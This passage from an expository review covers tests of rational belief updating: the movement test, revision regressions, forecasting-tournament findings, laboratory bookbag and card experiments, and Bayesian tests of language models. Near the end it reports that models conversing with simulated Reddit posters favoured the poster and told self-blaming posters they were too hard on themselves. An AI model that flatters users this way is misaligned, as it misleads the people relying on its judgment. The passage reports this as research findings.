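No such cutoff exists for too little movement. In another of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Suppose there are 100 days left, with the same small risk each day, and he has a 50% chance of getting through all of them. Each day without a gaffe raises the forecast by less than one percentage point. If he wins, the total movement is just 0.0026, about a hundredth of the initial uncertainty. A perfectly rational forecaster would see this little movement half the time. If he loses, the forecast drops to zero, and the movement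 averages about 0.50. Dividing the campaign into more and smaller steps would make the movement in the winning case arbitrarily small, so a single stream of tiny moves can never be evidence of irrationality.

With many streams, an analyst can average the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction and test whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain. This test can easily miss a moderate bias, even with a hundred resolved questions. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who received signals that were right three times in four. When a forecaster gave every signal 85% of its proper weight, the test detected the bias 13% of the time with 10 streams, 25% with 30 and 63% with 100. The results were almost the same for a forecaster who gave every signal 120% of its proper weight.

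Real questions may provide less information than simulated ones, because a single piece of news can move the forecasts on several of them. Augenblick and Rabin allow for this in their margins of error for human forecasters. They also advise against using the test when the total movement across all the streams is below 3, because many tiny steps like those in the politician example could then make a rational forecaster fail.

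They also recommend reporting the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% more movement than expected. In their simulations, this ratio was close to the weight the forecaster gave to the evidence. A weight of 0.75 produced a ratio of 0.73, and a weight of 1.25 produced 1.27. The match may not be as close for messier evidence.

### Steady drift can be rational

The martingale property requires the average change in a rational forecast to be zero, but it doesn't require rises and falls to be equally likely. A rational forecast can therefore fall month after month, although people often take such a run as proof that the forecaster should have started lower.

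Take an event that has a 10% chance of happening each month if it hasn't happened yet, and a question that closes in six months. The right probability is $1-0.9^6$, or 0.469. After a month in which nothing happens it is $1-0.9^5$, or 0.410. If quiet months continue, it falls to 0.344, 0.271, 0.190, 0.100 and finally 0. The forecaster can predict at the start that the next change will probably be a small fall. But there is also a 10% chance of a jump to 1, and

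$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.410 = 0.469.$$

A forecaster would be wrong to cut the forecast to 0.410 right away to get ahead of the trend. The forecast will fall six times in a row 53% of the time. The movement in that case is only 0.038, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.249, so anyone who looked only at the quiet streams would conclude that the forecaster underreacts. The streams in which the event happens offset this, with an average movement of about 0.49.

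Forecasts can also drift without a deadline. A forecaster at 0.8 might have an 80% chance of seeing mildly favourable evidence and moving to 0.85, and a 20% chance of seeing bad news and moving to 0.6. The average next forecast is still 0.8, but the forecast rises four times out of five. Selecting forecast streams by their outcome strengthens the effect. In the coin example, the forecast rises at every step whenever the answer turns out to be yes. If an analyst studies only events that happened, even perfect forecasters will seem to have updated too slowly.

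Slow forecasters also drift, because someone who moves halfway when news arrives has to make up the rest later. A long run in one direction is therefore weak evidence of underreaction, but only an average over all the questions, including those with sudden reversals, can confirm it. Even then, the average change detects underreaction poorly. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a forecaster who gave evidence 85% of its proper weight. With 100 streams, a test of whether the average change was zero detected the error only 8% of the time, compared with 63% for the movement test. The average-change test was much better at detecting a bad starting point. When the forecaster began at 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5 and then updated properly, it detected the error 52% of the time, compared with 6% for the movement test.

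### Do revisions predict errors?

Another test checks whether outcomes tend to be higher than the new forecast after a forecaster has raised it. If they do, the forecaster should have raised it further. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, introduced this approach for economic forecasts. The analyst fits a straight line to many revisions:

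$$\text{outcome} - \text{new forecast} = a + b \times (\text{new forecast} - \text{old forecast}) + \text{residual}.$$

A forecaster already knows the revision when making the new forecast, so if the forecaster is rational, the revision can't predict the error, and the slope $b$ should be zero. A positive slope indicates underreaction and a negative one overreaction.

Suppose the evidence warrants an increase of 0.4 on some questions and no change on the others. If a forecaster raises the forecast by only 0.2 when an increase is warranted, outcomes will average 0.2 above the new forecast, so the slope is 0.2 divided by 0.2, or 1. If the forecaster raises it by 0.6 instead, outcomes will average 0.2 below the new forecast, so the slope is −0.2 divided by 0.6, or −1/3. A forecaster who always moves $k$ times as far as they should has a slope of $1/k-1$. The outcome of a yes-or-no question is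 always 0 or 1, so individual errors are large and a reliable estimate of the slope requires many questions.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a slope of 1.2 for the average inflation forecast of a panel of professional forecasters. By this formula, the average moved less than half as far as it should have. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), however, found in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* that individual forecasters mostly moved too far. They examined 22 sets of professional forecasts of variables such as GDP, inflation and interest rates. The slope was positive in 17 sets when they used the average forecast, but negative in 14 when they used individuals' forecasts. For GDP not adjusted for inflation, the slope was 0.56 for the average and −0.22 for individuals.

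The two results are compatible because forecasters don't all see the same information. If two people are forecasting inflation, each might read a different one of two independent reports. Each report warrants raising the forecast by 0.1 points, so someone who had read both would raise it by 0.2. Each person correctly adds 0.1 for the report they read, so the average forecast also rises by only 0.1, which is too little given both reports, even though neither person underreacted. Bordalo and colleagues argue that real forecasters overreact to what they see themselves, and that their average is still too slow because nobody reacts to what the others see. This is another reason to be cautious about judging a language model against a human crowd, since a model that reacted to news exactly as the crowd did could still be reacting too little.

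### Jitter looks like overreaction

A negative slope doesn't prove that a forecaster gives evidence too much weight. If today's forecast is too high purely by accident, the revision will be too large and the outcome will tend to be lower than the forecast. The accident alone pushes the slope below zero. If $V$ is the average squared size of the warranted revisions and the forecasts contain independent random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the slope is

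$$b=-\frac{\sigma^2}{V+2\sigma^2}.$$

If a forecaster weighs all news correctly but has noise as large as the typical warranted revision, then $\sigma^2=V$ and the slope is −1/3, the same as for the forecaster who moved 0.6 instead of 0.4. On days without news, $V$ is zero and the slope is −1/2, the same as for someone who moved twice as far as they should. The jittery forecaster on the ten-day question has this slope on quiet days, because each rise of 0.2 leaves the forecast 0.1 too high.

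The movement test has the same weakness. Augenblick and Rabin show that independent noise adds $2\sigma^2$ of excess movement at each step, so more frequent forecasts make the problem worse. The effect is small if the noise is small. In one of their simulations, noise that usually kept a 50% forecast between 45% and 55% raised the ratio from 1 to only 1.02, and noise that usually kept it between 40% and 60% raised the ratio to 1.08.

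Overreaction and noise need different remedies. A forecaster who overreacts should give new evidence less weight, whereas one whose forecasts are noisy may already give it the right weight and could improve by averaging several forecasts. Bordalo and colleagues tried to rule out noise by using the revision of a forecast for one quarter to predict the error in a forecast for a different quarter, so that a slip in one number couldn't affect both sides of the equation. The slopes remained negative, which supports overreaction. This check would miss noise that affects both forecasts, such as a forecaster's passing optimism about the whole economy. A more direct method is to ask for the forecast again when there is no new evidence and measure how much it changes.

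Noise is especially a problem when researchers have to infer the forecasts. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the movement test to five language models choosing chemistry and biology experiments. After each batch of results, another language model read the first model's reasoning and estimated how likely the first model thought each option was to be part of the best design. Errors in these estimates would make even a rational model seem to overreact, so the researchers corrected for them. They still found excess movement at every step, and beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as after later ones. This is reasonable evidence that the models' beliefs moved too much, but correcting for errors in the estimates may not remove random changes in the models' own views.

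Augenblick and Rabin doubt that random changes in someone's real beliefs should be removed as a nuisance, because a rational person wouldn't have them. Both faults count against a forecaster, but neither the slope nor the ratio can show which one is present without a separate measure of the noise.

### A baseball algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin tested the win probabilities that the website FanGraphs updates after every play of a baseball game. In one game in May 2008, a home run that tied the score raised the San Diego Padres' chance of winning from 26.8% to 59.6%. Across 11,753 games from 2006 to 2010, the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction was 0.931, meaning the probabilities moved about 7% too little. The error is small, but with more than 900,000 observations, chance is not a plausible explanation.

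The algorithm calculates how often teams won from similar situations over roughly the past ten years. Augenblick and Rabin suggest several ways this could go wrong. If teams that lead late in a game now win more often than they used to, the old data will give the wrong probabilities. If the algorithm defines situations very narrowly, it will have few past games to compare and its probabilities will be noisy. It may also leave out relevant history. If a team that leads 2–0 always wins, its probability of winning should stay at 100% when the score becomes 2–1. An algorithm that uses only the current score might drop to 75%, because many teams that lead 2–1 were never ahead 2–0. Augenblick and Rabin point out that the algorithm is nevertheless well calibrated, so a calibration check would not have revealed the problem.

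They also tested prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, during more than 286,000 sporting events between 2006 and 2014. With prices read as probabilities, the ratio was 1.046. It fell to 1.012 when they removed very small trades, which seem to add noise to the price. Human forecasters showed much more excess movement, with a ratio of 1.20.

The market's result is less impressive than it looks because errors in opposite directions nearly cancel in the average. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, split data from the same exchange by the time left in the game. Prices generally moved too much early on, when a single goal or basket is weak evidence of who will win, and too little near the end, when it is strong evidence. The researchers found a similar pattern in the prices of options on the S&P 500 stock index,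 which moved too much until about two weeks before the options expired. They warn that other biases can also produce excess movement, so the market data can't prove that traders misjudge the strength of the news. But the split shows that a ratio near 1 for a whole stream can hide large errors in both directions.

### Predicting one forecast's revisions from another

A revision that can't be predicted from the forecaster's own record may still be predictable from someone else's forecast. In *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, Crosier (2026) compared prices on the exchange Kalshi with the National Blend of Models, a US government forecast that combines several weather models. The data cover 7,590 daily high temperatures from seven American cities. Traders bet on ranges such as 82–83°F, and the prices together give an average expected temperature. In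 the first hour after a market opened, the typical error of this average was about 10% smaller than the Blend's.

The movement test works for temperatures only if the forecaster also states their uncertainty, because a two-degree change may be large or small depending on the weather. But the martingale property applies to expected temperatures as well as to probabilities, so Crosier could test whether the gap between the two forecasts predicted the next change in either.

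The Blend moved weakly towards the market. For each degree by which the market was above the Blend, the Blend's next revision was 0.042°F higher on average, and by its final update the Blend had closed about 15% of the gap. The market moved 0.037°F for each degree of revision in the Blend. These rates are similar, but disagreements were usually much larger than revisions. A typical disagreement of 1.49°F moved the Blend by 0.063°F, while a typical revision of 0.43°F moved the market by 0.016°F. Crosier therefore concludes that the Blend moved about four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards the Blend.

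The result shows that the market price already reflected some of the information behind the Blend's later revisions. The Blend may still be using its own information well, because the martingale property is relative to what a forecaster knows, and traders can combine the official forecasts with other information, such as live temperature readings. The same comparison works for a language model that forecasts a question with a market price. If the gap between the model's forecast and the market price predicts the model's next revision, the model is taking in information later than the market.

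### Poor forecasters who pass

A forecaster who ignores all evidence passes the movement test until the question resolves, because both movement and uncertainty reduction are zero. Augenblick and Rabin accept this as a consequence of not looking at the evidence. Someone who misses news behaves just like a rational person who never had access to it. The error-on-revision test can't detect this forecaster either, because there are no revisions to study.

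Adding the outcome to the stream helps only partly, because a forecaster can still pass by making a well-calibrated first guess and never looking at the question again. As the table showed, the forecaster who stayed at 0.4 on the ten-day question passes if about 40% of such events happen.

Including the outcome lets the test detect forecasts that respond to irrelevant information. Suppose a program gives an event a 25% chance, then tosses an unrelated coin and changes its forecast to 50% for heads or 0% for tails. These changes have exactly the right average size, so the program passes until the question resolves. If the event's chance is in fact 25%, the average movement including the outcome will be 5/16 rather than the expected 3/16, so the program will fail over many questions.

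Time-averaged scores have nearly the opposite strengths, because they penalize stale forecasts heavily but penalize jitter only slightly. An evaluator who wants to catch both faults needs both measures.

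## How people revise forecasts in tournaments and in the laboratory

Much of what researchers know about how people revise real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project's tournament. Atanasov and colleagues studied its four seasons, which produced more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. Their main analysis covers 515 people who forecast alone and revised their answers on at least ten questions. The most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps. People often turn this result into advice, but most of the evidence suggests that other forecasters would gain nothing just by taking smaller steps.

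### Frequency, size and confirmation

Atanasov and colleagues measured three habits separately: how often forecasters re-enter the same forecast, how often they update, and how large their updates are. In their example, an imaginary forecaster answers the Syria question with 25%, 25%, 45% and 9%. The second 25% is a *confirmation*, so a quarter of this person's forecasts are confirmations. The update frequency is 3, because the first forecast counts as an update along with the two changes. Those changes are 20 and 36 points, so the average update is 28 points.

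The real forecasters were less active. On average they made two forecasts per question, including the first, although the typical question stayed open for 81 days. When they changed a forecast, they moved it by 20 points on average. They attempted 113 questions each and revised their forecasts on only 43, so on most questions their first forecast stood until the question closed.

These habits were stable. When the researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves, update frequency in one half had a correlation of 0.98 with frequency in the other. The correlation was 0.79 for update size and 0.75 for accuracy. An employer could therefore learn how a new analyst updates before enough questions had resolved to show how accurate the analyst was.

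The researchers then used people's habits on one half of the questions to predict their accuracy on the other half, so that a lucky run could not affect both. The table gives the predicted Brier scores, on the doubled scale, for an untrained forecaster who is one standard deviation below or above average on one habit and average on the other two. Someone average on all three would score 0.36.

| Habit | Low value | High value | Brier score at low value | Brier score at high value |
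|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 2.8 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Average size of update | 10 points | 31 points | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Share of confirmations | 1% | 37% | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Confirmation, which means re-entering the same forecast, matters least. It doesn't change the score, because the old forecast would have carried over anyway, but people who did it often were slightly less accurate. They logged in more than others did, so they weren't neglecting their questions. They may have looked at new evidence and wrongly decided that it changed nothing, but the data don't show what they were thinking.

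The differences are larger when the two habits are combined. Forecasters whose updates were smaller and more frequent than the median scored 0.292, while those whose updates were larger and less frequent scored 0.432. Calibration accounts for only about 15% of that gap. The rest comes from discrimination, which is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from those that don't.

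### Small steps and good first forecasts

To see where the advantage came from, Atanasov and colleagues scored each person's first and last forecasts on a question separately. Forecasters whose steps were one standard deviation smaller than average made first forecasts that were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. By the last forecast, the advantage had shrunk to 0.04 standard deviations. Among forecasts made in the final third of the time a question was open, step size made no difference to accuracy.

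Forecasters whose first estimate is accurate make smaller revisions because they have less to correct. Suppose two people read the same news and both conclude that an event has a 10% chance. One had started at 20% and the other at 60%, so the first moves 10 points and the second 50, and both are right to do so. If the second had moved only 10 points to match the first, the resulting forecast of 50% would have been much worse.

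The measure also favors people who start near 0 or 100%, since even strong evidence moves them by only a few percentage points.

Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no better than anyone else's, but their last ones were 0.18 standard deviations better for each additional standard deviation in update frequency. This is partly because people who keep updating make their last forecast later, when the question is easier. But frequent updaters were also more accurate in the final third of a question's life. They clicked on more news links and scored higher on tests of political knowledge and open-mindedness. People who took small steps didn't read more news, but they did better on tests of abstract reasoning. So update frequency seems to reflect how much information people gather, and step size seems to reflect how good their judgment was at the start.

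The type of question matters too. On about 73% of the questions, the deadline mattered and nothing had changed by the end. The right forecast on such a question usually falls gradually, which favors small steps. On the remaining questions, the link between small steps and accuracy was about a third as strong and not statistically different from zero. But only 165 people had answered enough of these questions, so a real link could have gone undetected. Atanasov and colleagues doubt that slow-moving events explain their results, because the tournament also covered upheavals such as the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. They accept that the pattern may not hold in fields such as sport or drug trials, where news is rare but decisive.

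Superforecasters took even smaller steps, averaging 11 points, and made about five forecasts per question. Among these 175 forecasters, smaller steps were associated with accuracy as strongly as in the main group. The association between update frequency and accuracy was weaker and could have been due to chance, which suggests that extra updates help less once someone already makes many.

### Making the steps larger or smaller

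Atanasov and colleagues used a simulation to explore what would happen if people changed their habits, which correlations can't show. They kept each person's first forecast and multiplied every later change by the same number, from 0.7 to 1.3. The Syria forecaster, for example, would go from 25% to 51% and then to about 4% with a multiplier of 1.3, and from 25% to 39% and then to about 14% with 0.7. The researchers then scored the last forecast in each altered series.

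Smaller steps made people less accurate, worsening their Brier scores by up to 4%. Steps that were 20 to 30% larger improved the scores, but only by 0.3%. Even the people who already took small steps would have gained slightly from larger ones. 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger steps and 25% with smaller ones, while 10% would not have gained from any change tested. For the median forecaster, the best steps were 10% larger than the ones actually taken.

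Trimming every update, as the popular advice suggests, would therefore have made the forecasts less accurate. The simulation is also only weak evidence for taking larger steps, since the gain from them was tiny. Choosing forecasters who took small steps would have helped far more than adjusting anyone's updates, because their last forecasts averaged a Brier score of 0.22, against 0.29 for those who took large steps.

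The simulation enlarges or shrinks good and bad revisions alike, so it can't show how much people would gain by reacting more to important news and less to trivia. It also starts from people's actual first forecasts, so it can't distinguish someone who gives new evidence too little weight from someone who hasn't fully corrected a bad first forecast.

### What the training experiment shows

The project also ran an experiment, randomly assigning about half of the participants to roughly an hour of training at the start of each season. The training covered finding *base rates* (how often similar events have happened), combining information from several sources and revising forecasts when news arrives. Trained forecasters were about 8 to 10% more accurate.

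Trained forecasters also made smaller updates, averaging 19 points compared with 22 for untrained forecasters. They made about 15% more forecasts per question, although this difference could be due to chance. In a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate change, smaller updates accounted for 29% of the training's benefit and more frequent updates for 17%. However, the share for smaller updates could be anywhere from 9% to 55%, and the share for more frequent updates could be zero.

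Atanasov and colleagues conclude that training made people take smaller steps, "which in turn boosted accuracy". The experiment provides better evidence that training reduced step size than that smaller steps improved accuracy. The project randomly assigned training, not step size, so the 29% is a causal estimate only if nothing else affected both step size and accuracy. Learning to use base rates probably affected both. Someone who looks up how often leaders like Assad lose power will make a better first forecast and then have less to correct, in which case smaller steps would be a by-product of the improvement. The comparison of step sizes may also be slightly biased, because the analysis included only people who had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions, and training may have influenced who did.

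The researchers point out that the training never told people to favor small updates, and they warn against concluding that such an instruction would improve accuracy. To test whether it would, a tournament would have to give the instruction to a random half of its forecasters. The simulation suggests that the forecasters who received it would do slightly worse.

### Twenty percent too much movement

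Augenblick and Rabin's ratio of 1.20, or 20% too much movement, came from human forecasters in the same tournament. The researchers used forecasts that 3,408 people made on 291 events between 2011 and 2014, and added the outcome as the last step of each stream. Without that step, the ratio was 1.32.

The 1.20 comes from a 2019 working paper by Augenblick and Rabin, later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* as Augenblick and Rabin (2021), *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. Caprini (2022), in *Analysis of Excess Movement in nflfastR's Win Probability Prediction Streams*, quotes the same figure from a 2020 version. Caprini also ran the test on two computer models that estimate a team's chance of winning during a game. The ratio was 0.960 for American football and 0.994 for baseball, and neither was clearly different from 1.

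Carelessness in entering numbers probably doesn't explain the human result. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that, to produce it, a forecaster whose real belief was 50% would have to make random errors with a standard deviation of 13 points, which they consider implausible. The same people also tended to show excess movement over time. Among those who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

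This seems to contradict the simulation, in which most people would have gained by moving further. But a poor first forecast can produce both results. Suppose the right probability is 40% and no news arrives. A forecaster starts at 10%, thinks again and goes to 30%. A larger step would have been better, so in the simulation this person moved too little. In the movement test the same person moved far too much. The initial uncertainty was $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, while the expected movement, including the step to the outcome, is

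$$(0.3-0.1)^2 + 0.4 \times (1-0.3)^2 + 0.6 \times 0.3^2 = 0.29.$$

Another difference is that the simulation scores only the last forecast, so its result depends on how far someone ended up from where they began, while the movement test adds up every revision along the way. A forecaster who swings back and forth before settling too close to the starting point will look too active in the movement test and too timid in the simulation.

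Further results from Atanasov and colleagues suggest that poor first forecasts are an important part of the explanation for excess movement. They subtracted initial uncertainty from movement for each forecaster. The difference should average zero, but it averaged 0.074 among people who made large revisions, who also had the worst first forecasts, and 0.006 among people who made small ones. It was also lower for frequent updaters (0.024) than for infrequent ones (0.044). If needless daily changes were the main cause, frequent updaters should have had the most excess movement.

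Faults other than overreaction could also produce the 20% figure. Augenblick and Rabin show that *base-rate neglect*, which in their model means giving too little weight to what one already believed, also causes excess movement. It leaves people too uncertain, whereas overreaction makes them too sure. Telling the two apart requires knowing what a rational person would have believed, which nobody knows for events such as a change of government in Syria. The 20% figure is good evidence that the forecasters weren't ideal reasoners, but it doesn't mean they should have reacted 20% less to the news.

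### Bookbags and poker chips

In a laboratory, the experimenter can calculate the correct probability. Psychologists in the 1960s did this with bags of poker chips. In a typical version, one bag has 70 red chips and 30 blue ones, and another has 30 red and 70 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws chips from it, putting each one back, and asks participants how likely it is that the bag is the mostly red one. Each red chip multiplies the odds that it is by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. After eight red chips and four blue, the odds are $(7/3)^4$, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. A person who gave each chip only half its proper weight would say 84%.

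People usually revised their opinions too little when they received new evidence. Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, a chapter first published in 1968, reports that the revisions were orderly and roughly proportional to the correct amount, and calls this shortfall *conservatism*. In three experiments, Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that the degree of conservatism was the same whatever the starting probabilities and did not change as evidence accumulated, but was lower when each piece of evidence was less informative.

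For decades, few researchers followed up this last result with very weak evidence. Augenblick and colleagues, whose betting-market results showed too much movement early in games and too little near the end, examined a survey of the field covering 21 papers and about 500 experimental conditions. In all of them, a single piece of evidence shown to participants pointed to the right answer at least 60% of the time. Researchers could therefore have wrongly assumed that conservatism applies to all evidence when it applies only to strong evidence.

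### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick and colleagues tested this with 500 people recruited online in 2021. A computer chose one of two card decks with equal probability and showed the participant one card from it. One deck had more diamonds and the other more spades, and the participant knew the exact numbers. The two decks mirrored each other, so if 55% of one deck's cards were diamonds and the card was a diamond, the probability that it came from that deck was 55%. Across the 16 strengths of evidence used, the right answer ranged from just over 50% to about 95%. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made mental arithmetic difficult. Each person answered 12 questions, and more accurate answers improved their chance of being one of the five people chosen to receive a $100 bonus.

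Almost everyone moved in the right direction. Very weak cards, however, had more than twice their proper effect on average, and very strong cards only about two-thirds. The change from overreaction to underreaction came at a right answer of about 64%, or 2.5 decibans of evidence. If $S$ is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the curve that the researchers fitted to the answers is

$$\text{perceived strength} = 0.88 \times S^{0.76}.$$

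The table shows the answers that this curve implies.

| Right answer | Strength of evidence | Answer implied by the curve | Weight given ÷ proper weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.2 decibans | 51.9% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 0.9 decibans | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 2.5 decibans | 64% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 4.8 decibans | 72% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 9.5 decibans | 83% | 0.7 |
| 95% | 12.8 decibans | 88% | 0.7 |

The pattern does not seem to come from people disliking answers such as 50% or 50.5% and moving to the next convenient number. When a card carried no information, 96% of the answers were exactly 50%. In a second experiment with another 500 people in 2024, the researchers also used starting probabilities of one-third and one-quarter, where the convenient numbers are different, and found the same pattern.

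A third experiment used basketball instead of cards. The researchers asked 500 fans for a team's chance of winning, described what happened next, such as a basket that increased the team's lead, and asked again. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the last quarter, which are much stronger evidence. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came in the third quarter. The right answers were estimates from an outside model, so the benchmark is less certain than in the card experiments. But the fans knew the game well and had no calculations to do, so the pattern is less likely to be just a product of difficult arithmetic.

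### How one person can make both errors

According to Augenblick and colleagues, both errors arise because people usually know whether news should raise or lower a forecast but can only guess how strong it is. Knowing that their guess is rough, they shift it towards the strength of typical news, so they overestimate weak news and underestimate strong news. In the extreme case, someone who treated every piece of news as worth 2.5 decibans would give a 1-deciban rumor two and a half times its proper weight and a 10-deciban announcement only a quarter of its proper weight.

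If this is right, people who judge the strength of evidence badly should make both errors more, and they did. The pattern was stronger in people whose answers were more erratic, in those who scored lower on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, and in early rounds, before participants had practiced. The idea that some people are cautious and others excitable would not easily explain these results.

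How people revise also depends on the question they are asked. In *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating* (2026), Fan, Liang and Peng gave people the same evidence and asked them either to infer a hidden state or to forecast a future outcome. People underreacted when inferring the state and overreacted when forecasting the outcome, largely because they used different shortcuts. People infer a hidden state in the bag and card experiments but forecast outcomes in tournaments, so the point at which they switch from overreaction to underreaction could be quite different for real forecasts.

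Professional economic forecasters also make both errors. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that they revise too much on average, overreacting to some public information but underreacting to other information.

### A month of daily news

The two errors can add up when small news arrives every day. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and reads one report a day for 30 days. Each report is independent and has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in one direction or the other. Twenty are favorable and ten unfavorable, so the right forecast after a month is 72%. Someone who weighed each report according to the curve from the card experiment would reach 81%. A strong unfavorable report then arrives, with a likelihood ratio of 9. The right forecast falls to 22%, but this person gives the report too little weight and lowers their forecast only to 47%.

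Both mistakes contribute to the final error of 25 points. The forecaster had already raised the forecast too much in response to the weak news, and then lowered it too little when the strong news arrived. In log-odds, each daily step was about one and a half times as large as it should have been. The movement test squares the steps, so near 50% the movement from each report would be more than twice the proper amount.

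This person needs to react less to the daily reports and more to the rare decisive one, so neither "react more" nor "react less" is good advice. A single multiplier, like those in the tournament simulation, would reduce one error and worsen the other. That may be one reason the best multiplier helped so little, although nobody measured the strength of the news that the tournament's forecasters saw.

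Saving up small reports to judge together might not solve the problem. Augenblick and colleagues found that people reacted less to several cards shown at once than to one card as strong as all of them combined. So a forecaster who overreacts to each day's report might underreact to a summary of a month's reports. People also seem to look for the wrong evidence. In another part of the experiment, participants could buy cards before answering, and they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

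All of this assumes that people notice weak news, and the researchers accept that people sometimes ignore it. Good Judgment's forecasters revised their forecasts on fewer than half of their questions, so many of them can't have been reacting to small daily reports. They were more likely to let their forecasts go stale than to overreact. An automated forecaster that read every report and revised its forecast each morning would be much more likely to overreact.

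## Language models tested on problems with a known correct update

A language model can take much the same test as the people who judged bags of poker chips. The experimenter sets up a process, such as a coin with a fixed bias, reveals the results gradually, and compares the model's probability at each step with the probability given by Bayes' rule.

Some of these tests found that models revise their probabilities too little, and others found that they revise them too much. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in which models the researchers tested and how they asked for the probability.

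### A hundred coin flips

Samanta and colleagues tested seven models from two families that anyone can download, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The models had between 3 and 70 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. Each model saw 100 flips of a coin that came up heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. After $t$ flips with $h$ heads, the correct probability of heads is again $(1+h)/(2+t)$, so the correct updates quickly get smaller. A head on the first flip should raise the forecast from 0.50 to 0.67, but after 75 heads in 100 flips, another head should raise it only from 0.745 to 0.748.

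The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly. But the smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

A model's starting assumptions, or priors, could explain the first error. Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly follow Bayes' rule when they see biased coin flips, and that their errors come mainly from poor priors. A model that expects a fair coin will lag behind the formula. But priors don't explain the overshooting, because after 100 flips even someone who had expected a very lopsided coin should be close to the observed share of heads.

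The wording of the question might explain the overshooting. The prompt was "Predict the next flip", the model had to answer A or B, and the researchers read the probability it gave to each letter. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best way to guess right as often as possible is to say heads every time. A model that did this would give heads a probability near 1 without treating the coin as certain to land heads. The overshooting therefore shows that these letter probabilities are bad forecasts, but it is weaker evidence that the models misjudged the coin.

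The models' error also depended on how many coin flips came in each message. The smallest Qwen model had an average error of 26 percentage points when each flip came in its own message, 15 points when ten came together and 18 points when all 100 came together. Larger models were less sensitive to the grouping.

### Knowing the user but not the rating

In another task, the models had to work out what type of film viewer a user was. Samanta and colleagues sorted users of a film-rating site into four types and told the models each type's average rating for 50 films. They hid the titles, so the models couldn't use general knowledge about films. The models then saw one user's ratings of those films and gave probabilities for the user's type and for the user's rating of one more film, for which they had no averages. An ideal reasoner picks the right type 82% of the time after 20 ratings.

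The table gives the distance between each model's probabilities and the ideal reasoner's, averaged over the test. The distance is the percentage of probability that would have to move to make the two match, so 0 means a perfect match and 100 means no overlap.

| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
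| Llama 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Qwen 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |

Larger models were better at identifying the user, but their probabilities for the rating were mostly worse. The ideal reasoner had an advantage because it started with information about how each type tends to rate the last film, while the models had to infer this from the other films. Every model lacked that information, so this doesn't explain why the distance grew with size, but overconfidence might. If four stars has a 40% chance and a model gives it 100%, the distance is 60, even if the model identifies the user's type correctly.

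The researchers also told each model which type it had picked as most likely, but this only modestly improved some of the rating predictions.

### Talking with patients and posters

People often exaggerate or play down what they report. To study this, Samanta and colleagues took 100 medical cases and had another language model play the patient. Some patients described their symptoms accurately, some exaggerated, some minimised and some insisted on their own diagnosis. The researchers compared the tested models' judgments with the urgency labels in the original data, because Bayes' rule gives no exact answer for these cases.

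The same gap appeared. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned about 80% probability to the patient's true style, but errors about urgency stayed roughly constant as more symptoms came in. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models wrongly classified 54% to 95% of urgent cases as emergencies.

Taking part in the conversation, compared with reading the same symptoms without replying, lowered the final probability of the correct urgency level by 5 to 17 points for five of the seven models. The two largest models showed no clear effect.

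The last task used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Models rated the poster less likely to be at fault when they talked with a simulated poster than when they only read the account. This bias was strongest early on, when the posts gave mostly background, and it shrank in the larger models as more facts arrived. It raised the final error when the poster was at fault and lowered it when the poster wasn't, so the average error hardly changed for most models, and a benchmark that reported only the average would not show the bias.

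The poster's tone did not clearly change the final verdict, but it changed the replies. When posters rightly blamed themselves, models told them they were being too hard on themselves in 6 to 20% of turns, compared with at most 5% for other posters. The early bias looks like a prior in the user's favour, which larger models then correct. But the models' reassurances stay in the conversation and may influence later answers as if they were evidence.

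### Whether a model's own probabilities fit together

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tests a model's updates against the model's own probabilities. In one example, the question is whether a speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". In separate runs, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each author before and after the evidence, and the probability it assigned to the evidence given each author.

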